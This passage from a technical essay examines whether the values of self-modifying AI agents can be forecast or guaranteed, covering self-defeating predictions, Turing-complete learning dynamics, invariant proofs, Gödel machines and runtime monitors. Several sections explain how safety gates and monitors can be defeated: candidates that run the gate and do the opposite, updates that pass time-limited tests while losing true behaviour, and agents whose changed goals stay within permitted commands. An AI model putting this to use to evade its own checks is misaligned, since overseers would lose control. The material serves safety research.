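Keeping the forecast secret can also work. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) describes a predictor, Alice, who seals her prediction in an envelope that Bob opens only after he acts. Bob can't defy a prediction he doesn't know, so self-reference alone does not stop one agent from predicting another. A gate's forecast is harder to keep secret, because accepting a modification reveals the verdict. Hiding the gate's code does not restore the general guarantee either. As Moser and colleagues note, a candidate that defeats the gate exists even if nobody can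 find it. Secrecy may still help in practice, since a candidate that nobody can find is unlikely to cause harm.

A forecaster with far more computing power than the agent has an advantage only in some cases. The table shows how yes-or-no forecasts perform when the agent is built to do the opposite of what is forecast.

| | The agent hears the forecast before acting | The forecast stays secret |
|---|---|---|
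| The agent can run for as long as it needs | Always wrong | Wrong if the agent has the forecaster's code and data |
| The agent must act within a fixed number of steps, and the forecaster can run for longer | Always wrong | Can be right, by simulating the agent |

More computing power does not help the forecaster when the agent hears the forecast, because even a very simple program can read an answer and do the opposite. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) proves related limits on prediction that apply even to devices more powerful than any Turing machine. It does not rule out a second device that can predict whatever defeats the first. Similarly, Scriven notes that someone with n options can defy at most n − 1 predictors at once. For example, if two predictors disagree about a person with two options, that person can't prove both wrong, although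 this doesn't show which predictor to believe.

If the agent has no time limit, making the forecaster faster doesn't help, even when the forecast is secret. If the forecaster needs a billion steps, an agent with the forecaster's code and data can repeat the calculation in slightly more than a billion steps before it acts. A fixed time limit on the agent prevents this. Moser and colleagues explain that a gate which simulates each candidate for up to T steps takes more than T steps to run, so a candidate that runs the gate can't finish within the limit.

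The limit has to cover everything the agent does before it acts, because an agent with a memory can spread a long calculation over many short steps. Suppose the toy agent stores the gate's code, runs one instruction of it at each update, and holds w at 0.9 until the code finishes. If the gate predicts that w will never fall below one half, the agent then sets w to 0, and if the gate predicts a fall, the agent keeps w at 0.9 forever. Any gate that always answers is therefore wrong about whether w ever falls. But a gate that has to predict only the first 1,000 updates can predict them correctly by simulating them all. The simulation takes more than 1,000 instructions, so the agent won't finish running the gate's code within those updates.

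## Can ordinary learning be undecidable, and does noise change the answer?

A candidate that defeats a gate must contain a program that runs the gate. Ordinary learning contains no such program, because the learner only shifts weight towards whatever has been working. But a simple learning rule can carry out any computation if its numbers are infinitely precise, and some questions about where the learning leads are then undecidable. Whether this matters for real agents depends on how much noise they face and how their memory works.

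### The replicator dynamic

Biologists and game theorists describe this kind of learning with an equation called the *replicator dynamic*. A learner divides its choices among m strategies, and xᵢ is the share of strategy i. A payoff matrix A lists what each strategy earns against each other one. The shares change at the rate

ẋᵢ = xᵢ((Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx),

where (Ax)ᵢ is what strategy i earns on average against the current mixture and xᵀAx is what the mixture as a whole earns. Strategies that beat the average grow and the others shrink. In biology, the shares belong to species in a population. In machine learning, they can be the probabilities with which a player picks each action, against an opponent who starts from the same mixture and learns in the same way.

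With two strategies, the outcome is easy to predict. If pursuing the original goal always earns the toy agent 0.4 and pursuing the rival always earns 1, the original goal's share w changes at the rate ẇ = w(1 − w)(0.4 − 1). This is −0.054 at w = 0.9, and w falls towards 0. Whatever the payoffs, w can never reverse direction, because its direction depends only on its current value, and reversing would take it back through values it had crossed the other way. With three or more strategies, the shares can circle forever, as they do in rock-paper-scissors.

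A system is *Turing-complete* if it can simulate every Turing machine. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, prove that the replicator dynamic is Turing-complete for some payoff matrix. The same matrix works for every program, because the program and its input are encoded in the strategies' starting shares. The program halts with a given output exactly when the shares enter a matching region. So no algorithm can decide, for all starting shares and every region, whether learning will ever reach that region.

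### How a game can carry out a computation

The proof turns a Turing machine into a game in seven steps:

1. **Write the machine's configuration as three whole numbers.** One records the tape from the head rightwards, one records the tape to the left of the head, and one records the internal state. If the head reads 5, with a 2 to its right and a 7 and then a 3 to its left, the tape numbers are 25 and 37. If the machine writes 6 and moves right, they become 2 and 376.
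2. **Find a smooth motion that follows these numbers.** An earlier construction supplies differential equations, built from polynomials, that track the machine's successive configurations.
3. **Wrap the motion onto a sphere.** The numbers can grow without limit, so the proof reverses the projection that map-makers use to flatten a globe, which fits an infinite space onto a finite sphere. Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda and Daniel Peralta-Salas had already done this in work on fluid flow. Their sphere has 17 dimensions and their polynomials have degree 58.
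4. **Extend the motion to the space around the sphere.** Adding xᵢ(1 − ‖x‖²) to each equation, where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre, changes nothing on the sphere and pulls other points towards it.
5. **Shift the sphere until every coordinate is positive.** Populations cannot be negative.
6. **Read the equations as a model of populations.** In a *generalised Lotka–Volterra* system, each population's growth rate is a constant plus a weighted sum of products, such as x²y. Any polynomial motion of positive quantities takes this form when each equation is divided by its own variable.
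7. **Treat each product as a population.** The growth rate of x²y is twice that of x plus that of y, so it is again a constant plus a weighted sum of the same products. Converting these populations to shares, with one extra strategy, gives the replicator dynamic.

The game needs at most about 1.25 × 10¹⁷ strategies. Andrade and colleagues regard this bound as loose.

### What the theorem does not show

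The theorem concerns regions that the construction supplies. If the strategies are dispositions, it therefore does not show that it is undecidable whether a harmful one will ever have more than half the total share. Extending the theorem to a particular value property would require a game in which the machine halts exactly when that property fails.

The same gap affects Andrade and colleagues' argument that it is undecidable in general whether learning converges to an equilibrium, a mixture from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. They reason that this is a special case of asking whether learning reaches a region. But a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable, so the claim needs its own proof. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) notes that convergence results exist for some kinds of game, including two-player games in which one side's gain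 is the other's loss.

Even in the Turing-complete game, we can predict that the learner will do about as well as any fixed strategy, without knowing which strategies it will use. This is because the replicator dynamic has bounded *regret*, which means that its total earnings never fall more than a fixed amount below what the best single strategy would have earned.

The construction also needs exact real numbers. Infinitely many configurations have to fit on a finite sphere, so some must be arbitrarily close together. Once one side of the tape holds a 20-digit number, neighbouring configurations are less than 10⁻³⁷ apart, while ordinary 64-bit arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits.

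Finally, the theorem assumes continuous time, but computers learn in steps. The stepwise version of the replicator dynamic is the *multiplicative weights* algorithm, which multiplies each share by exp(η(Ax)ᵢ) in every round and then rescales the shares to sum to 1. With a smaller step size η, the algorithm follows the continuous motion more closely, but the error can still grow exponentially with time. Andrade and colleagues show that, for any k, a small enough η lets the algorithm simulate every machine whose outcome is settled within k steps. (Their stated error of about 2η per round is too large to prove this, because the number of rounds grows as 1/η. The standard error estimate is proportional to η², which is small enough.) Anyone can find out what such a machine does by running it for k steps, so this result does not make anything undecidable.

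Andrade and colleagues left open whether multiplicative weights is Turing-complete, and no later paper appears to have settled the question. Results about continuous time do not automatically carry over to discrete time, because stepwise versions of the replicator dynamic can behave quite differently from the continuous version and even become chaotic, as *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (2024) discusses.

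Work on neural networks comes close to filling the gap. *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* (2020) constructs an error function on which gradient descent follows a Turing machine step by step. But the machine's tape has a fixed length, and the construction uses one dimension for each possible configuration. A tape of 100 binary cells would need more than 10³⁰ dimensions.

Questions about a network that has stopped learning can also be undecidable if its outputs are fed back to it as inputs. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves this for networks with whole-number weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, all started from a single known point. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that networks only four units wide can be Turing-complete when run in such a loop. Working in steps therefore doesn't rule out undecidability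 by itself. But undecidability requires that the numbers passed around the loop have no limit on their length, since otherwise the system would have only finitely many states.

### Chaos and computation are separate barriers

Braverman and colleagues distinguish Turing-completeness from chaos, or sensitivity to initial conditions. Chaos makes the exact state hard to predict, but averages may still be predictable. For example, under the earlier rule that doubles w and drops its whole-number part, for almost every starting value w spends equal time in equal-sized parts of its range. Turing-completeness can make even the averages uncomputable.

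A system can be chaotic or able to simulate a universal Turing machine without being both. *Topological entropy of Turing complete dynamics* (2024) constructs universal Turing machines that are not chaotic by a standard measure. *Computational Dynamical Systems* (Cotler and Rezchikov, 2024) proves that a large class of strongly chaotic systems cannot simulate a universal machine if the simulation must tolerate some error in each configuration.

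Long-run averages can be uncomputable even for an agent whose whole state is one number. Suppose w changes by the rule wₜ₊₁ = awₜ(1 − wₜ), with a fixed between 0 and 4. *Ulam meets Turing* (Rojas and Yampolsky, 2025) shows that for some values of a, almost every starting value of w leads to the same long-run distribution, but no program can compute that distribution. A program can compute these values of a to any precision, so the difficulty does not come from a badly specified rule.

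Rojas and Yampolsky tune a so that w stays near chosen repeating cycles for longer and longer stretches. This controls the share of time that w spends near each cycle, and some choices of these shares are uncomputable. Averaging many simulations does not help, because nobody can calculate how long they must run. Such values of a are rare for this rule, but Rojas and Yampolsky suspect that similar behaviour may be common in systems with more dimensions.

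### How noise makes averages computable

These uncomputable averages depend on very fine detail, which noise destroys. Braverman and colleagues prove three theorems about systems that apply a fixed rule at each step and then move the state at random by a distance of about ε.

| Theorem | Assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A | A program can compute the rule, the state stays in a closed and bounded space, and the noise is uniform within a distance ε | For almost every ε, a program can calculate the system's basic long-run distributions to any precision |
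| B | The noisy system has only one long-run distribution, and a program can compute the rule quickly | The time needed grows at most as a power of 1/α, where α is the permitted error |
| C | The noise follows a bell curve, and the rule is easy to integrate | For errors smaller than the noise, the time needed grows only as a power of the number of correct digits |

If both powers were 2, going from three correct decimal places to six would take a million times as long under Theorem B but four times as long under Theorem C. The time grows more slowly under Theorem C because bell-curve noise makes the distribution very smooth at small scales, so short formulas can describe it piece by piece.

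The proof of Theorem A starts from the fact that noise spreads the state over a ball of radius ε at every step, so each basic long-run distribution must cover at least one such ball. These distributions occupy separate regions, so only finitely many fit into a bounded space. A range of length 1 with ε = 0.01 has room for about 50 of them.

A program can then divide the space into small cells and find which cells the state can reach from each one. It shrinks the cells until it has separated the regions that the state cannot leave. Each region has one long-run distribution, which the program finds by ruling out distributions that another step would change. The theorem excludes some exceptional values of ε, where the number of regions can change and the program may therefore never separate them.

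Under the doubling rule, noise makes w harder to forecast but its long-run distribution easier to calculate. Without noise, a start at exactly 0.3 leads to 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and w repeats those four values forever. If each step adds noise of up to 0.001, wrapping around at the ends of the range, the disturbance from the first step grows to about the size of the whole range within ten steps. Nobody can then forecast w much further ahead than that, even from a perfectly known start. But the long-run distribution is now uniform for every start, so calculating it no longer requires knowing where w began.

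An agent's long-run distribution may be a poor guide to its behavior during its useful lifetime. Suppose noise moves the toy agent between w = 0.9 and w = 0.1 about once in a billion updates. In the long run, the agent spends half its time at each value, but someone who uses it for only a million updates will probably see only the value it started with. The upper bound on how long a noisy system takes to settle can also be enormous. With bell-curve noise, it is of the order of exp(1/ε²) steps, or about 10⁴³ when ε = 0.1.

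Noise also affects whether a property ever fails. Bell-curve noise can move w anywhere in its range in a single step, though usually with a tiny probability. Given unlimited time, w is therefore certain to fall below one half, so it is only worth forecasting how soon and how often this happens. With bounded noise, w may never fall below one half. Suppose we add noise of up to 0.01 in either direction to the original toy rule, and every batch scores at least 0.6. If w is at least 0.5, its next value is at least 0.45 + 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.5, so w can never leave the range from 0.5 to 1.

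### How much computation survives

Noise limits a system's memory but does not remove it. A state between 0 and 1 with noise of size ε can hold roughly 1/ε distinguishable values, or about log₂(1/ε) bits. Noise of one part in a million leaves about 20 bits.

*Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure* (Braverman, Rojas and Schneider, 2018) shows that forecasting such a system takes little memory too. For a suitable rule with bell-curve noise of size ε, a program can calculate the long-run distribution to within δ using memory that grows only as a power of log(1/ε) + log log(1/δ). The paper also proves that any method needs memory at least proportional to that sum, so this one is close to the best possible.

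The proof of the lower limit uses a noisy system that imitates a Turing machine with a short tape. The range from 0 to 1 is divided into intervals, each standing for one configuration of the machine and a step count. The rule sends the state to the middle of the interval for the next configuration, and the noise is small enough that it rarely pushes the state into a neighbouring interval. If the machine accepts its input, the state passes through a long series of intervals reserved for that case. Otherwise it starts again. The long-run distribution therefore shows whether the machine accepts, and calculating that distribution takes about as much memory as the machine might use.

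Braverman, Schneider and Rojas (2019), in *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems*, extend the idea to physical systems in general. They define a system's memory as the most information it can carry from one step to the next. They propose that a system with s bits of memory, however long it runs, can compute only what an ordinary computer could with memory bounded by a fixed power of s. They have proved this only for certain noisy systems.

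Unlimited space gives a system unlimited memory, because its configurations can then stay a fixed distance apart. *Analytic one-dimensional maps and two-dimensional ordinary differential equations* (2021) shows that even a rule that updates a single unbounded number can simulate Turing machines despite small disturbances. The 2012 conjecture by Braverman, Grigo and Rojas that noise removes all uncomputable behaviour from systems with finitely many dimensions can therefore be true only if the space is also bounded.

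The noise must also be the same size everywhere. Cotler and Rezchikov construct a smooth rule on a disc that simulates a universal machine and tolerates some error in every configuration. This tolerance shrinks towards zero as configurations become more complicated, so any fixed amount of noise eventually exceeds it.

### Training, digital memory and finite machines

Training a network with a fixed number of weights resembles the noisy case, because the random choice of batches disturbs every step, but it does not satisfy all the theorems' assumptions. *On the gradient conjecture at infinity* (2026) cites strong evidence that, in most cases, the weights of deep networks do not stay within any bounded region but drift slowly towards infinity. A finite dataset also gives only finitely many possible batches, so the noise does not spread evenly around each point. And if the training data come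 from users whose behaviour changes, there may be no fixed rule and so no long-run distribution. The theorems make it less likely that uncomputable averages are a practical problem in training, but they do not forecast how any real network will behave.

They provide even less protection for an agent with a digital memory that can keep growing. The toy agent runs a program Q and sets w to 0 if Q halts. Noise of 0.01 would erase Q's tape if the agent stored it in the later decimal places of w. But if the tape were in ordinary computer memory, the same noise in w would leave Q untouched, and deciding whether w ever falls below one half would still require solving the halting problem for Q.

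Digital memory resists noise because it corrects errors before they accumulate. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping at each step. If the machine keeps three copies and resets them all to the majority value after each step, the chance of an error falls to about three in a trillion. More copies lower it further. The memory grows by adding cells rather than packing more information into existing ones, so each bit stays equally easy to read. Braverman and colleagues therefore give a computer with unlimited storage as an example of a physical system that is Turing-complete despite noise.

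A language-model agent that saves notes and code to disk is a system of this kind if its storage can grow without limit, even if its weights never change. The model may choose its words partly at random, but that randomness need not affect a saved program running on ordinary hardware. If the program's outcome can alter the agent's instructions to itself, whether the agent's goals ever change can remain undecidable.

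With a fixed amount of memory, every such question becomes decidable in principle, because a deterministic machine must eventually halt or return to an earlier state. With 20 bits of memory, it does so within 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps. If the machine makes random choices with known probabilities, a program can calculate the chance that it ever enters a given set of states by solving a finite set of equations. The questions also remain decidable when the machine receives outside inputs, provided only finitely many are possible at each step, because a search can try them all and find every state the machine could reach.

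The search can still be impractically long, and the fast methods for noisy systems do not shorten it much for large networks. Braverman, Rojas and Schneider prove their memory bounds in detail for one dimension. In d dimensions, the memory their method needs grows as a power of d, but the running time can grow exponentially with the memory. Dividing a 1,000-dimensional space into cells one-tenth as wide as the space in each direction produces 10¹⁰⁰⁰ cells, and a language model's weights form a space with billions of dimensions.

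## What can be guaranteed when no general test exists?

Searching every possible state is impractical for a large network, and no general test works for every agent, but a guarantee about one agent needs neither. Its designers can prove an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that no permitted modification can break. The proof has three parts:

1. The initial agent meets the condition.
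2. If an agent meets the condition, so does every agent that one permitted modification can turn it into.
3. Every agent that meets the condition has the value property.

By induction, the agent then keeps the property however many times it changes.

### Proofs about one design

The condition often has to be stronger than the property it guarantees. Suppose the toy agent can edit its learning rate η, which starts at 0.1, and w updates by the rule wₜ₊₁ = (1 − η)wₜ + ηeₜ, where every batch score eₜ is at least one half. An agent with w = 0.9 has the property "w is at least one half", but if it has raised η to 1.5, a batch scoring 0.5 lowers w to 0.3. The condition "w is at least one half and η is between 0 and 1" holds forever, provided the designers forbid edits that take η out of that range. Some of the forbidden edits would have done no harm.

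*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* gives an example from learning theory, where some guarantees that a learner will generalise from limited data hold whatever the data look like. A self-modifying learner keeps these guarantees only if one fixed capacity limit covers every model its edits could lead to. For example, a learner that can keep raising the degree of the polynomial it fits needs a maximum degree. Without one, it may become unable to generalise from a limited amount of corrective feedback.

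*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) applies invariants to Antaḥkaraṇa, software for running agents. Its developers rechecked the invariants at each of six releases, which added learning, control of many agents at once and a contained form of self-modification. The original rules about safe actions held unchanged every time, and one release needed no new rule. A computer also checked a model of the safety-critical core, but that result covers the running program only as far as the model matches it. Six successful checks don't show that a seventh release will pass, whereas an inductive proof would cover every release that made only permitted changes.

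An invariant proof also assumes that the agent can't alter the rules about which modifications it may make. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if a program can rewrite all of its own source, then for any safety rule written there, some sequence of edits removes it. The code meant to enforce the rule can be removed in the same way. The agent may never make those edits, but ruling them out unconditionally requires a barrier outside the program, such as hardware that the program can't write to.

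*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent with a barrier of this kind. The agent edits the software around its language model, and a separate program grades its work where the agent can neither read nor change the grading code. Even with this barrier, two of the checks that the human operator had written were exploitable for a full iteration before they were fixed.

### Accepting only proved improvements

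An agent that can rewrite all of its code can still offer a guarantee if it makes only changes that it has proved to be good. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed such an agent:

1. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, its environment, the cost of computing and its utility function.
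2. While the solver acts, the searcher builds proofs. Its instructions allow it to add only axioms, valid inferences and direct observations of the machine's own state.
3. The searcher looks for a *target theorem*, which states that running a particular rewriting program at a particular time has higher expected utility than carrying on as before.
4. When it finds one, the machine runs that program, which may replace any of the software, including the searcher and the utility function.

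If the machine doesn't rewrite itself now, it keeps searching for other rewrites, so a target theorem also shows that it would not do better by waiting. Schmidhuber therefore calls the resulting changes globally optimal, although the comparison covers only rewrites that the existing searcher would find.

The machine can adopt a new utility function only if it proves that the change is better according to the old one. It must also account for everything the new code will do, including later rewrites. The machine therefore resembles Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, except that it uses proofs instead of perfect calculation. It preserves the formal utility function, which in Schmidhuber's main example is the total reward the machine receives. If repeating one simple action forever earns the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including its proof searcher.

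Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If the axioms T are consistent, they remain consistent when we add the false axiom that T is inconsistent. A machine using this enlarged set could prove falsehoods without contradicting itself. To rely on its proofs, the machine needs true axioms, including those about its hardware and surroundings.

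### Improvements that the gate blocks

A gate that requires proof is sound if its axioms are true, but Moser and colleagues show that it blocks infinitely many real improvements. In their example discussed earlier, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on the input 0. For any machine M, suppose the current agent runs M and then outputs 1, while the candidate outputs 1 immediately. The candidate is an improvement exactly when M never halts.

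If every real improvement had a proof that the gate accepted, we could solve the halting problem by running M and checking possible proofs in turn, until either M halted or we found a proof that the candidate was an improvement. So some improvements have no acceptable proof. There must be infinitely many of them, because a programmer could add any finite number to the gate by hand.

In this example, the missing proofs are proofs that the current agent fails. If we know that the current agent scores 0, a record of the candidate's run proves that the candidate is better. A value property such as "never outputs 0" is harder to prove, because the proof must cover the candidate's behaviour on every input. A sound gate for such a property must reject infinitely many safe successors, even when the current agent is simple and well understood.

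Löb's theorem can block further changes. A rewrite that leaves a proof searcher in place may be beneficial only if what the searcher later proves is true, and the machine may be unable to prove this. Having to account for later rewrites protects the utility function but makes the first proof harder to find.

Some improvements are still easy to prove. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of part of the searcher and takes very little time to make. He also argues that Rice's theorem matters little to a machine that will meet only a limited number of events in its lifetime. A more practical difficulty with proofs about learning systems is that developers evaluate these systems through noisy observations. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces proofs with statistical evidence.

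Current self-improving agents mostly rely on tests. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own coding software and uses benchmark results where Schmidhuber's design requires a proof. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists other systems that judge changes by running code. These systems can adopt improvements that nobody could prove beneficial, but they lose the guarantee that every accepted change is good.

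### Building agents from proved parts

Designers can avoid judging finished agents by building them only from parts they have already proved safe. Melo and colleagues propose starting with a finite set of models that have the desired property and a finite set of operations that preserve it. Every agent built from these models using these operations then has the property too.

For example, suppose the toy agent has two basic updates. One leaves w unchanged, and the other moves it a tenth of the way towards a batch score of at least one half. Updates can be combined by performing one after another or by averaging their results. Both basic updates keep w between 0.5 and 1 if it starts there, and both ways of combining updates preserve this property. Four short proofs, one for each basic update and one for each way of combining them, therefore cover infinitely many updates.

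A filter extends the method to models that nobody has proved safe. A judge function checks each output, and the filter replaces any unacceptable output with one that the judge is known to accept. The filter only has to check the outputs that the model produces, so it works even if there are infinitely many possible inputs. If the filter stays fixed, the model can change in any way without breaking the guarantee, as long as the model always halts.

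Melo and colleagues build halting into the system because the judge cannot check the output of an agent that never halts. They suggest either a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state or a utility function with a penalty that grows over time until it outweighs any reward. The counter is the stronger safeguard because the penalty works only while the agent still has that utility function and acts on it, which is part of what the designers are trying to guarantee.

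The filter takes extra computing time, and its substitute outputs may be useless. It also needs a judge function that correctly defines acceptable behaviour, which Melo and colleagues regard as the main practical difficulty.

Melo and colleagues' construction requires only one proof about one design, and the proof that the filter works is the same for a model of any size. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a self-modifying agent restricted to finite machines that halt would still need a guarantee covering every such machine it might become, which no algorithm can provide in general. But a particular claim can be proved even when no algorithm solves the general problem. For example, no algorithm can settle every question about whole numbers, yet a short proof shows that the square of every even number is divisible by four.

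The filter checks one output at a time, so it also avoids the impractically long search he warns of. His objection does apply to an agent that can replace the filter or add unproved operations.

### Testing within fixed limits

Developers can also guarantee a test result instead of the property they care about. Moser and colleagues give a program a *bounded score* of 1 if it outputs 1 on the input 0 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. Their search for an improvement considers at most B proposals and allows G steps to generate each one:

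1. Run the current agent for up to T steps to find its bounded score.
2. Generate the next proposal, or skip it if this takes more than G steps.
3. Run the proposal for up to T steps, and return it if its bounded score is higher than the current agent's.
4. Repeat for the remaining proposals, and report failure if none is better.

This procedure always halts and returns only proposals that raise the bounded score. If all B proposals appear in time and at least one raises that score, the procedure finds one that does. The limits can vary from case to case, provided the procedure can calculate them before it starts.

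The same approach works for an agent that interacts with an environment if the number of steps, the possible actions and observations, and the computing time per step are all finite. The probabilities and rewards must also be computable fractions, because no algorithm can always tell whether two computable numbers are equal. The calculation may still be far too long, since ten possible observations at each of 20 steps can produce 10²⁰ histories to evaluate.

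### Updates that raise the test score and lower the true score

A guarantee about the bounded score doesn't extend to the true score, which has no time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which each update raises the bounded score but lowers the true score.

Suppose there are 2k tasks, numbered from 0, and the correct answer to each is 1. Version i of the agent, where i runs from 0 to k, behaves as follows:

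- On tasks numbered below i, it outputs 1 immediately.
- On tasks from i to 2k − i − 1, it waits for T + 1 steps and then outputs 1.
- On the remaining i tasks, it outputs 0.

The bounded score counts only correct answers given within T steps, so it equals i. Including the slower correct answers gives the true score, 2k − i. The table shows the case of six tasks.

| Version | Correct and fast | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
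|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 to 5 | None | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | 2 and 3 | 4 and 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 to 2 | None | 3 to 5 | 3 | 3 |

If the tasks test whether the agent still acts on its original goal, the agent loses half of its good behaviour while passing every check, even though nothing in the example tries to deceive the gate. Each update makes one answer faster and another wrong. The gate does not detect the loss because the answer that becomes wrong was slow and already counted as a failure.

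A gate that treated wrong answers as worse than late ones would reject these updates, but the construction still works if each version also waits T + 1 steps before giving a wrong answer, because the gate then records only a timeout. Moser and colleagues recommend retesting periodically with a longer time limit, which would reveal the lost answers. They leave open how fast the true score can fall when whoever proposes the updates adapts to the schedule of these longer tests.

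The possible loss is limited because the true score can never be lower than the bounded score. Every answer that counts towards the bounded score is also correct without a time limit. If an agent answers 95 of 100 tasks correctly in time, and the gate accepts only updates that raise this number, the true score will never fall below 95. A high bounded score at the start therefore protects performance on the tested tasks, but not on others.

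### Stopping bad actions as they happen

Some guarantees don't require prediction. No general test can determine whether a program will ever output 0, but a monitor can block every 0 before it leaves the machine. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) shows that checking programs before they run can enforce exactly the decidable properties, so monitors can enforce some policies that advance checks cannot.

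Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, works out which policies a monitor could enforce by watching a program and stopping it just before a violation. Such a policy must meet three conditions:

- Whether a run complies depends on that run alone, and not on what the program would have done in other runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can put it right.
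- Every run that breaks the policy does so within a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called *safety properties*. For example, a monitor can enforce the rule "send no messages after reading a file" by recording only whether the program has read a file.

A ban on leaking secret information fails the first condition, because we can't tell whether a message depends on a secret without knowing what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. The rule "nobody waits forever" fails the third condition, because any finite wait might still end. Setting a maximum wait makes the rule a safety property, but a monitor can enforce it only if the limit is counted in program steps rather than seconds, because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program.

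Hamlen and colleagues show that meeting the conditions is not sufficient. A monitor may be unable to observe the relevant events or may lack the computing power to recognise a violation in time. The program must also be unable to tamper with the monitor. Schneider adds that designers have to identify every way of performing a forbidden action, for example every route by which a program could send a message.

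The policy "still has the original goal" can be enforceable if the goal is explicit. A monitor that can read the toy agent's w can block any update that would lower it below one half. A trained network has no such number, so the monitor can usually observe only the network's behavior. Whether an agent has a goal also depends on what it would do in situations that have not arisen, so the policy fails Schneider's first condition.

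Suppose the toy agent chooses between 1 − r units of the original goal and r units of the rival, and r is never above 0.3. An agent with w = 0.9 and one with w = 0.3 both choose the original goal every time, so their records are identical, even though only the first would choose it if both options offered the same number of units. Longer observation helps only if it includes choices on which the two agents differ.

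The third condition causes trouble when a goal concerns the distant future. An agent that spends years gathering resources might be preparing to pursue its original goal or a different one, and it may be impossible to tell which from any finite part of the record.

Designers can instead enforce a stricter rule that covers only visible actions, such as a list of permitted commands. Schneider notes that a stricter policy may also block harmless runs, and at the extreme a monitor could allow nothing. A list broad enough to keep the agent useful still gives it some choice, which an agent whose goal has changed can use to pursue the new goal without breaking the rule.

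## Do small differences in training lead to different values?

An agent can follow rules about its visible actions and still pursue a changed goal, so people still have reason to forecast the goal itself. In principle, the starting weights, the data and the random seed determine the result of ordinary training, which should make the goal easier to forecast, but rounding errors on graphics processors can vary between runs. Developers also want a forecast before they pay for the run. They might base it on an earlier, similar run, but that works only if small differences in training have small effects.

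### How fast an error grows

Suppose w changes by some rule wₜ₊₁ = f(wₜ), and a forecaster's estimate of w is wrong by a small amount δ. After one step the error is about |f′(w)|δ, where f′(w) is the slope of f at w. After t steps, the original error has been through t such multiplications. The *Lyapunov exponent* λ is the long-run average of the logarithms of these slopes:

λ = average of ln|f′(wₖ)| over all steps k.

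An error that starts at δ₀ therefore grows roughly as δₜ ≈ δ₀ exp(λt).

If λ is negative, errors shrink. The original toy rule multiplies every error by 0.9, so λ = ln 0.9, or about −0.105, and a forecaster who knows the batch scores predicts later values of w more accurately than earlier ones. If λ is positive, the forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δₜ equal to Δ and solving for t gives the forecast horizon:

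t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Now suppose the toy agent overcorrects, so that wₜ₊₁ = 3.8wₜ(1 − wₜ). A high value such as 0.9 falls to 0.342, then rises to 0.855. For this rule λ is about 0.43, so errors grow by about 54% per step on average. An error of 0.000001 grows to 0.1 after (1/0.43) × ln(100,000), or about 27 steps. Measuring w a thousand times more precisely delays this by only about 16 steps.

Errors grow unevenly. From w = 0.9, the first three steps multiply a small error by about ten, but the fourth cuts it to about twice its original size because the slope there is close to zero. The formula also stops applying once the error is large. After the first step, w stays below 0.95, so the error levels off. Beyond the horizon, a forecaster may still be able to predict the long-run distribution of w.

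### Changing a single weight

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how sensitive the training of real networks is to small changes. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a network's starting weights.
2. Train the network up to some step t.
3. Make two copies and change the weights of one of them slightly.
4. Train both copies to the end with the same batches in the same order and all other random choices fixed.
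5. Compare the results.

With no change at step 3, the two copies finish exactly the same, so any difference at the end comes from the change. One of the experiment's measures is the *loss barrier*. The researchers move in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and record how far the error rises above the level expected from the errors at the two ends. If the error does not rise above that level, they treat the two networks as lying in the same valley of the error function.

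They first trained a small image classifier from random starting weights. A change about 0.01% as large as the starting weights produced a high barrier, and so did a change to a single weight. In a run of 25,000 steps, the same changes had much less effect if they were made about 125 steps in, and after the halfway point only changes about a tenth as large as the starting weights produced any barrier. Using a wider, shallower network and raising the learning rate more slowly at the start both made training more stable, but the two together did not remove the early sensitivity.

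Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, found a similar pattern with a change of size 10⁻⁷. In one of their networks, making the change before about step 2,500 led to a high barrier and different predictions, while making it later had far less effect.

Developers who adapt a language model usually start from a network already trained on a large body of text. Kwok and colleagues found such *pre-trained* networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than random ones, but more pre-training sometimes reduced stability. They fine-tuned the language model BERT from versions saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps of pre-training, and the version with the most pre-training had the highest barriers on two of the five tasks. Longer pre-training also reduced stability in OLMo, a model with a billion weights.

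These results show sensitivity to initial conditions, but the horizon formula also assumes exponential growth. Kwok and colleagues tracked the distance between the two copies of the image classifier throughout training and found that it did not grow exponentially. The curves for initial changes of different sizes also nearly coincided, although under the formula a smaller change should take longer to produce a given distance. A developer therefore can't use the formula to calculate how much further ahead extra precision would let them forecast this network's weights.

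### Why the learning rate matters

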